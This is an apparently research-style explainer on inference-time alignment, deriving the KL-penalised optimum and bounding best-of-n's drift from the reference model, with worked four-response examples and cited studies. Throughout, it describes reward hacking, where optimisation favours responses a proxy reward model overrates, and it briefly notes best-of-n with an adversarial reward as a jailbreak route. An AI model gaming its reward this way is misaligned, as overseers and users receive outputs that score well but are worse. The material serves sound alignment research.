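# Search-based inference-time alignment and the KL penalty: best-of-n, guided decoding and drift from the reference model

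## The reward objective, its divergence penalty, and two ways to pursue it

Aligning a language model means making its responses match what people want from it. Developers can train the model further, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until better responses become more likely. They can also leave the weights alone and use extra computation each time the model answers, for example by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This second approach is called inference-time alignment because it happens during inference, when people use the finished model.

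Both approaches usually start from the same objective, which is the expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Training methods often compute both terms, while many inference-time methods compute only the score. Whether omitting the penalty matters depends on how far the method diverges from the original model without it, and on how reliable the score is at that distance.

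### Models, scores and divergence

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write it:

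π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For a given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over every response it could write. Researchers call this distribution a "policy". Alignment starts from a policy called the reference model, π_ref.

Scores come from a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarising Reddit posts, describes a typical recipe. Labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model r to raise the logarithm of

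σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first summary. Only gaps enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The resulting number is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality people want. Some of the proxy's faults are measurable. On news articles, which lay outside its training data, the project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

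The standard measure of departure from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E_π denotes an average over responses drawn from π, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because a response that π produces often and π_ref almost never produces adds a lot, while one that π_ref produces but π no longer does adds nothing. If π produces a response that π_ref never could, the divergence is infinite.

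### The objective and its optimum

Putting the pieces together gives the KL-penalised objective:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as central to many alignment methods, some of which train the model and some of which only steer its decoding. The positive coefficient β is the amount of reward a policy must gain to offset each nat of divergence. At β = 0.8, for example, it must gain 0.8 units of reward per nat.

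The objective has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines; *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out a compact version. Fix a prompt and define

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where the sum runs over all responses and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π_tilt(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

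J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_tilt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_tilt. The tilted distribution π_tilt is therefore the unique optimum, with value β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π_tilt. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same task as imitating the tilted distribution.

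The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π_tilt as the posterior.

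The tilt multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep their original relative frequency. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by normalizing their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's outputs.

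As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the optimum approaches the reference model. As β shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that every setting in between gives the highest expected reward possible at its level of divergence. Liu and colleagues approximated different values of β without retraining by mixing the next-token scores of a reference model and an aligned one, then asked the mixed model how to make a fake credit card. With β effectively infinite, the response gave instructions. At the β used in the original training, the response advised against it. At a tenth of that value, the response still objected but began to lose coherence.

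### Four responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A is common and mediocre, B is somewhat better, C is the best, and D is a rare response that the reward model badly overrates. With β = 0.8, the tilted distribution is as follows.

| Response | π_ref | Proxy reward | True reward | exp(r/β) | π_tilt | π_tilt / π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 3.49 | 0.117 | 0.23 |
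| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 12.18 | 0.244 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 3 | 42.52 | 0.540 | 2.84 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 148.41 | 0.099 | 9.92 |

Multiplying the second column by the fifth gives 1.745, 3.655, 8.079 and 1.484. These add up to Z = 14.963, and dividing each product by Z gives π_tilt. The last column is the density ratio, the factor by which each response's probability has changed.

The average proxy reward rises from 1.71 under the reference model to 2.62, and the average true reward from 1.67 to 2.22. The divergence is 0.57 nats, so the objective is 2.62 − 0.8 × 0.57 = 2.16. A policy that always returned D would collect the maximum proxy reward of 4 but diverge by log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, for an objective of only 0.32. Always returning C, the best response by true reward, scores 3 − 0.8 × 1.66 = 1.67. This is slightly worse than the reference model's 1.71, because the penalty applies to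 concentrating probability on any response, good or bad.

Varying β shows what the penalty is holding back.

| β | Probability of D | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (reference model) | 0.010 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.57 | 2.62 | 2.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.358 | 1.74 | 3.27 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.885 | 3.90 | 3.88 | 0.34 |
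| approaching 0 | 1 | 4.61 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. The true reward peaks at about 2.23, near β = 0.7, and then falls sharply, a pattern that researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. The right β is easy to pick here only because the table lists the true reward, which developers normally don't have.

Real systems have too many possible responses to list in such a table, but a sample can stand in for the full list. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from a reference model, gave each the same starting weight, and applied the tilt to that pool. It measured the quality of the result with a second reward model, which it treated as the true reward.

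### What the penalty is for

A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and its scores outside that range can be worthless. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the KL term, one of which is to keep the policy's outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains the penalty the same way.

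Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a classifier built from Amazon reviews as the reward. Without a divergence penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same string of words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced more varied gibberish with the same score, because the bonus did not keep the text close to natural language.

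This protection has limits, though, as the four-response example shows. If β stays at 0.8 but D's proxy reward rises from 4 to 8, the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 0.94, and the average true reward drops from 2.22 to 0.14. Because the tilt is exponential in the reward, a large enough error outweighs the penalty at any fixed β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, whose extreme values are not rare enough. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that restricts how far the policy can move but leaves the proxy as wrong as before. That seems fair, but a hedge is still worth having when nobody knows where the reward model's errors are.

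The KL penalty would be useful even if the reward model were perfect, because it also preserves fluency and variety. Korbak and colleagues observe that, without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or spreads it over several only if they tie. A model that can produce only one response is a poor language model, even if that response is excellent. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task, asking labellers to judge style and relying on the KL term for coherence and relevance. The term can keep text fluent without making its content acceptable. When a coding bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language working, their model learned to write sexually explicit text in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

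The variety that the penalty preserves depends on how much the reference model had. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on tasks with many valid solutions. On one planning task, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept a diversity index at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same setting cut that success rate to 20.7%, while a rival method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training reached 81.6%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation when the base model is already capable, but hinders learning when it is weak.

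A third argument concerns abilities unrelated to the task. Beirami and colleagues state the common view that a small divergence largely preserves what the reference model could do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much the models forgot of old ones. Divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting closely in a toy image problem (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit) and less closely in language models (0.71). This held for both supervised and reinforcement learning.

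Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the expected correlation, at moderate strength, on one dataset and often a negative correlation on another, but each comparison had only six data points. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the old skills. So divergence may be a decent predictor of forgetting even if penalizing it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

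Some developers now leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, dropped it on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. This rule leaves far less error to exploit, so the strongest reason for the penalty becomes much weaker. That reason still fully applies when the score is a learned estimate of human preference.

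### Training the model or searching its outputs

The tilted distribution is hard to sample from even though its formula is known, so practical methods have to approximate it. In the fiction task of Ziegler and colleagues, continuations were 24 tokens long and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, which makes Z a sum over roughly 10^113 strings.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) divides methods for approximating the optimum into two families. It states the objective as maximising expected reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. This is the penalised problem in another form, with β as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. Learning-based methods adjust the model's weights in small steps by gradient descent until the model itself approximates the optimum. Search-based methods freeze the weights and look for high-reward responses during decoding, the process of turning the model's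 probabilities into text.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a single 6.7-billion-parameter model. Search avoids that training but adds a smaller amount of compute to every response. Zhou and colleagues stress that one guiding signal can also steer any number of frozen models, including commercial ones whose weights and token probabilities are hidden. Search methods differ in how often they use that signal. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) separates sequence-level methods, which score complete responses and return the best, from token-level methods, which alter the probability of each next token during generation.

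Freezing the weights also changes which arguments for the penalty apply. Search cannot make a model forget, because it leaves the model and its answers to all other prompts unchanged. But the unreliable reward model and the loss of variety remain problems. A search that always finds the top-scoring response to a prompt will find D, just as a badly trained policy will.

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian picture, training and decoding are two ways of reaching one target, the posterior π_tilt. This holds for a search procedure only if it is designed to reach that target. A procedure that generates finished responses and ranks them by r(x, y) has no KL term in its rule, and adding one is hard because divergence is an average over a whole distribution and is not defined for a single response. In the four-response example, the same response, C, could come from the reference model, which writes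 C 19% of the time and has a divergence of zero, or from a system that returns C every time and has a divergence of 1.66 nats.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the software can compute the probability that the policy in training assigns to each response it writes, and so can subtract β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) from the score. In a search procedure, the frozen model supplies π_ref(y|x), but one has to derive or estimate the probability that sampling, scoring and discarding will end in y. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats an inference-time procedure as a map from one policy to another. The resulting policy is the induced distribution, which is how often each response would appear if one ran the procedure many times on the same prompt. The objective penalizes this distribution's divergence from π_ref.

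Zhou and colleagues' own paper shows how easy the question is to overlook. After stating the constraint, they set it aside to design the search, and later write that sampling a limited number of continuations from the frozen model "implicitly enforces" it. This is plausible because a response that the reference model almost never writes will rarely appear among a handful of samples. But the claim is about the distribution the search induces, and whether it holds depends on the number of samples, the length of text scored at each step and the reward model.

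## Best-of-n: the distribution it produces and how far it drifts

Best-of-n is the simplest search method. It draws n responses to a prompt independently from the reference model, scores each one with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. For any n, the distribution of returned responses has an exact formula, so we can calculate how far it drifts from the reference model.

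### The distribution of the winner

We can lay all possible responses end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, from lowest proxy reward to highest, giving each a segment as long as its probability under π_ref. In the four-response example, A covers 0 to 0.50, B covers 0.50 to 0.80, C covers 0.80 to 0.99, and D covers 0.99 to 1. Picking a point uniformly at random and taking the response whose segment contains it is the same as sampling from the reference model. Best-of-n picks n points this way and returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost one.

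All n points fall to the left of a position t with probability t^n. Write F(y) for the probability that a fresh draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. These are the right and left ends of y's segment, so the rightmost point lands there with probability

π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues prove this for a finite set of responses with distinct rewards. If several responses have the same reward and the software picks among tied candidates at random, the formula gives the total probability of the tied responses, which keep their original relative probabilities.

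The best-of-n distribution depends only on the order of the rewards. Raising D's proxy reward from 4 to 8 doesn't change it, because D already had the highest reward. Under the tilted distribution with β = 0.8, the same change raised D's probability from 0.10 to 0.94.

| n | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.551 | 0.039 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
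| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.823 | 0.149 | 1.54 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 2.87 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

As n grows, best-of-n first stops selecting A, then B, and finally C. Between n = 16 and n = 100, the overrated response D becomes the usual selection, and the average true reward drops from 2.53 to 1.10.

### The KL formula is an upper bound

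Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression in the last column is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. For years researchers had used it as the exact value. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls it "the exact answer", and Beirami and colleagues list half a dozen papers that also treat it as exact, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

The picture of points on a line shows where the formula comes from. The rightmost of n uniform points has density n·u^(n−1) at position u, while a single uniform point has density 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the rightmost point, which is log n + (n−1) × E[log u]. That last average works out to −1/n, which gives

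KL = log n − (n−1)/n

But this measures the drift of the point, and the user receives only the response whose segment contains it, not the point's position within the segment. Discarding information can never increase KL divergence, a result called the data processing inequality, so the divergence of the responses is at most that of the points. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a similar proof using exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. It also shows that the two divergences are equal when no two responses have the same reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution, so that every segment is infinitely thin.

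OpenAI's post states the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single outcome has positive probability. A language model's distribution over finite texts consists only of point masses, so the formula is at best an approximation for language models.

The formula can greatly overestimate the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). At n = 100 the true divergence is practically log 2, or 0.69 nats, and it never exceeds that value. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. Once best-of-n returns the best response nearly every time, more samples barely change the distribution. In general, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε), where ε is the reference model's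 probability for the top-scoring response. For D, that is 4.61 nats.

The divergence can also level off in stages. In another of the paper's constructions, the best response has probability 1 in 10,000 and four others share the rest equally. The divergence flattens early, once best-of-n reliably returns the best of the four common responses, and rises again only when n nears 10,000.

The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. Beirami and colleagues show that it overshoots by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws coincide. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is small when n²δ is far below 1. With δ at one in a million and n = 100, the error is under 0.02 nats. Long open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked a nine-billion-parameter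 Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20.

Their replacement uses one extra piece of information, the probability ε that the reference model assigns to the response actually returned. Let s = (1−ε)^n, the chance that n fresh draws would all miss that response. The estimate is

s × [ log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1−s) × log( (1−s)/ε )

This would be the exact divergence if the returned response were the top-scoring one and each lower-scoring response had negligible probability. In the four-response example at n = 100, it gives 1.66 when the winner is C and 3.59 when the winner is D. The average is 2.88, and the true value is 2.87. At n = 4 the average is 0.61 and the true value is 0.56, so it removes only about a third of the old formula's error.

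The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture. A single estimate can be far off, as the 1.66 and 3.59 above show, so one has to average over many runs.

In the older papers, plots of reward against KL that used the formula overstated the KL of best-of-n, so its real trade-off is at least as good as the published one.

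### No response becomes more than n times as likely

A much simpler argument gives a limit of another kind. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, and the probability of that is at most n × π_ref(y). Therefore

π_n(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ n

The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the cap holds for any rule that returns one of n independent draws. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves it for a variant that adds random noise to the scores before taking the highest. The noise also imposes a second cap, which depends on the range of the rewards relative to the size of the noise and can be much lower than n.

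Since KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, the cap implies KL ≤ log n. The bound on KL doesn't imply the cap, because an average can stay low while one response becomes enormously more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calculates the divergence of a policy that copies the reference model except that, a fraction α of the time, it returns one particular response whose original probability is q. When α is small but much larger than q, the divergence is roughly α log(α/q). If the reference model writes a response once in a billion times, returning it 1% of the time gives a divergence of about 0.16 nats. With 0.64 nats, the upper bound for best-of-4, a policy could return that response nearly 4% of the time, while best-of-4 itself can return it at most four times in a billion.

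This is why a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed reward errors. A policy can assign a tiny probability to rare responses with huge scores and reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Limiting KL divergence can still help against some rare responses. The same researchers used an optimiser to find a token string that a reward model scored highly, but its log-probability under a Llama chat model was about −1,340. Returning it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

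*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same results, notes that capping the odds ratio of every action works where a KL penalty fails. It compares such a cap to quantilizers, which sample from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. Best-of-n imposes a cap of this kind automatically. If the reference model writes a disastrous response once in a million times, best-of-100 does so at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model gives every disaster a perfect score. This is reassuring only while n times the probability of a disaster remains small. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get it to produce what its developers tried to prevent.

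Other measures of drift weight large ratios more heavily than KL does, so they grow faster with n. Mroueh bounds the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio under the reference model and subtracts one, by (n−1)²/(2n−1). From n = 4 to n = 100, the KL bound rises from 0.64 to 3.62, less than sixfold, while the chi-squared bound rises from 1.3 to 49.

### Reading the ratio from ranks

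Computing a density ratio normally requires the probability of a response under both distributions, which commercial models often hide. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, observed that best-of-n doesn't need them. When no two responses share a score, the length of y's segment, F(y) − F⁻(y), is exactly π_ref(y). Dividing F^n − F⁻^n by it leaves

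π_n(y) / π_ref(y) = F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)

For C at n = 4, where F = 0.99 and F⁻ = 0.80, the terms are 0.970, 0.784, 0.634 and 0.512. Their sum is 2.90, which matches 0.551/0.19. Each of the n terms is at most 1, so the sum is again at most n.

The right-hand side contains only F and F⁻, which are both frequencies. They can be estimated by drawing a pool of responses from the reference model, scoring them, and counting how many score below y and how many score no higher than y. Raising the estimated frequencies to a power would introduce bias, so Schweisthal and colleagues average over all groups of n−1 responses in the pool, using a closed formula that avoids listing the groups. The pool needs at least n−1 responses, and the same pool also works for every smaller n.

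They use the ratio to predict from logs of ordinary use how well best-of-n would perform. Suppose a company has one response per prompt from the reference model and a record of how users reacted. It can estimate the average true reward at n = 4 or n = 64 before deploying best-of-n by weighting each reaction by the response's ratio and combining this with a model of the reactions. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over best-of-n's outputs gives its KL divergence, so a developer who can only sample from the model can estimate the drift too. Beirami and colleagues' estimator also needs the probability of the returned response.

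### Best-of-4 against the tilted distribution

In the example, best-of-4 and the tilted distribution with β = 0.8 drift almost equally far from the reference model, 0.56 and 0.57 nats, but they shift probability among the responses differently.

| | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.551 | 0.039 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Tilted, β = 0.8 | 0.117 | 0.244 | 0.540 | 0.099 | 2.62 | 2.22 |

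The tilted distribution has the higher proxy reward because it is the optimum for that measure. It achieves this partly by returning D two and a half times as often as best-of-4 does, which lowers its true reward. Best-of-4 multiplies D's probability by 3.94, just under its cap of 4, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by 9.9.

This comparison depends partly on the example's numbers. D's proxy reward is a full point higher than C's, and the tilt weights that lead exponentially. If D scored 3.1 instead of 4, a tilted distribution with the same divergence would return it 3.7% of the time, slightly less than best-of-4's 3.9%. The gap between the two methods also shrinks as n grows. At n = 100, the tilted distribution with equal divergence has β of about 0.28 and gives D a probability of 0.65, against 0.63 for best-of-100. D is also only moderately rare in this example. If the reference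 model wrote it once in a million times, best-of-100 would return it about once in 10,000.

The cap, however, holds for any prompt and any reward model. In every case, best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the responses, so overrating a response makes it more likely to be selected only if the error raises its rank, and inflating its score beyond that has no effect.

### How close it comes to the penalised optimum

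At β = 0.8, best-of-4 scores 2.12 on the penalised objective, only 0.05 below the tilted distribution's 2.16. By the identity in the previous section, it is therefore 0.06 nats from the optimum. Several results suggest that gaps this small are common, although the strongest results rest on unrealistic assumptions.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum become equivalent as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, that the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and that n = e^(mδ), where m is the number of tokens and δ is the KL budget per token.

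Under these assumptions, only the mix of tokens in a response affects its reward. The probability that the reference model produces an m-token response whose mix lies δ nats per token from its usual one is roughly e^(−mδ). So e^(mδ) draws will include mixes up to that distance but hardly any beyond it. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring mix within that distance, which is also the solution to the KL-constrained problem. Yang and colleagues complete the argument by showing that any policy that stays within the KL budget and gets nearly the optimal reward must be close to the optimal policy.

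The theorem has two limitations in practice. First, the number of samples grows exponentially with response length. A budget of 0.1 nats per token takes about 22,000 samples for 100 tokens and more than 10^21 for 500. Second, the theorem guarantees only that the per-token divergence between the two distributions goes to zero. The total divergence could keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the response length.

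Their numerical checks are perhaps more encouraging than the theorem. With randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Mroueh gives a guarantee for finite n and bounded rewards, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. For the four-response example at n = 4, the guarantee is too loose to be useful because it allows a divergence of more than 2,000 nats.

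*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) addresses two questions that Yang and colleagues left open. One is whether the equivalence holds when each token depends on earlier ones, as in any real language model. It does for models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, if the reward is a sum of local terms. The result again concerns divergence per token with exponentially many samples. A penalty for repeated words can be a sum of local terms, but a learned reward model that judges an answer as a whole generally isn't.

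They only partly answer the other question, which was when the two methods agree on short outputs. For a single-token output with continuous rewards, they find the exact condition. When each response has negligible probability, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n F(y)^(n−1), while the tilted distribution multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. These match for every y only if r(y) equals β(n−1) log F(y) plus a constant, so the cumulative distribution of rewards must rise exponentially up to a maximum. For discrete outputs, the only kind a language model has, they show in one special case that the gap shrinks with the square of the vocabulary size, but the general discrete case remains open.

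By the same algebra, when no single response has much probability, best-of-n on any reward is almost exactly the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with log F(y) in place of the reward and β = 1/(n−1). Log F(y) is the logarithm of the response's percentile among the reference model's outputs, so it can't exceed zero, however much the reward model overrates a response.

Best-of-n responds only to ranks, so it suits win rate, which many evaluations report. Comparing it with the reference model takes n + 1 responses, n for best-of-n and one for the reference model. Each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1) if there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general. In the example at n = 4, the win rate is 0.77 by proxy reward, against a bound of 0.80, and 0.74 by true reward.

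As the win rate rises, each further gain requires more drift. When repeats are rare, n = 10 gives a win rate of 0.91 at 1.40 nats, while reaching 0.99 takes n = 100 and 3.62 nats. For a three-outcome model, Beirami and colleagues plotted best-of-n's trade-off next to the best achievable one. The curves nearly coincided, although best-of-n and the optimal method produced visibly different distributions.

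Both did better than a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of responses reach that score, the procedure's KL divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. At 1.40 nats it wins 88% of the time, slightly less often than best-of-10, but it needs only four draws on average. It also makes no response more than about four times as likely as it is under the reference model. So best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily for a given amount of computation or a given cap on the density ratio.

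Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, evaluate best-of-n without using KL. They compare it with every method that can only sample from the reference model and query an imperfect reward model, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical responses. Under this measure, best-of-n achieves essentially the best possible true win rate if n is tuned, but it still suffers from reward hacking when n is too large.

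### What takes the place of the penalty

The best-of-n selection rule ignores the KL penalty. It returns the candidate with the highest score, regardless of how likely the reference model was to generate it.

The number of candidates limits how far best-of-n can drift from the reference model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar describe best-of-n as "implicitly maintaining" the KL constraint, much as Zhou and colleagues said of their own search. For best-of-n, it is a theorem that the KL divergence cannot exceed log n − (n−1)/n and that no density ratio can exceed n. Large drift is also unlikely to happen by accident, because the divergence grows so slowly with n. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples.

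Limited drift also limits how much best-of-n can raise the average reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies a softened version of the method, shows that when rewards run from zero to some maximum, the average can rise by at most that maximum times the square root of half the divergence.

So n controls drift much as β does, with a large n corresponding to a weak penalty. But it can't replace β entirely, because with a penalty the amount of drift depends on how much reward the drift gains. Suppose every proxy reward in the example shrank to a hundredth of its size, so that the four responses were almost equally good. At β = 0.8 the tilted distribution would stay within 0.0001 nats of the reference model, since there would be almost nothing to gain by drifting. Best-of-4 would still drift by 0.56 nats and improve the reward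 by less than 0.01.

The bounds also assume that the software selects once, among complete responses. A method that selects after every chunk of text can multiply a response's probability by up to n each time.

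## Search and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like the n of best-of-n, so the policy can keep moving away from the reference model for as long as training continues. To limit this drift, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Most search methods have no such penalty, but experiments since 2022 only partly support the assumption that they therefore lack a protection that training has.

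### How training applies the penalty

In each training cycle, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. To apply the KL penalty, the software subtracts β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) from each score, computing this log ratio by adding up the log ratios of the individual tokens. It then adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average penalized scores become more likely and the others less likely. The log ratio for a single response can be positive or negative, but its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model.

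In the four-response example with β = 0.8, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every log ratio is zero. D's score of 4 is far above the average of 1.71, so training makes D more likely. As D's probability rises, so does its penalty. Once D is 9.92 times as likely as at the start, its penalty is 0.8 × log 9.92 = 1.84 and its net score is 2.16. At the tilted distribution, the other three responses also have net scores of 2.16, because C has a smaller penalty and A and B get a bonus for having become less likely. No response is above average any more, so the updates cancel out.

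Implementations don't always follow this method. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared putting the penalty in the reward, as above, with putting it directly in the loss, the function that the software minimises. The plain log ratio gives the right gradient on average when it is in the reward. When it is in the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise to training without pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

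GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a different estimate of the divergence in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of this estimate minimises KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, whereas the objective penalises KL(π‖π_ref). Some published findings about the KL penalty are therefore about a somewhat different penalty. Training with GRPO's estimate stayed stable, but using the correct gradient gave better results. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, the relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

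### One set of weights for every prompt

Training maximises the penalised objective averaged over the training prompts, with the same β for all of them. A policy with an average divergence of 5 nats could be 50 nats from the reference model on a tenth of the prompts and unchanged on the rest. The penalty also does not measure drift on prompts outside the training set. Best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the reference model on every prompt, including those outside the training set.

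Each gradient step also changes weights that all prompts share, so a reward error on one prompt can affect the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their faulty checker accepted the right answer to each problem and also one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

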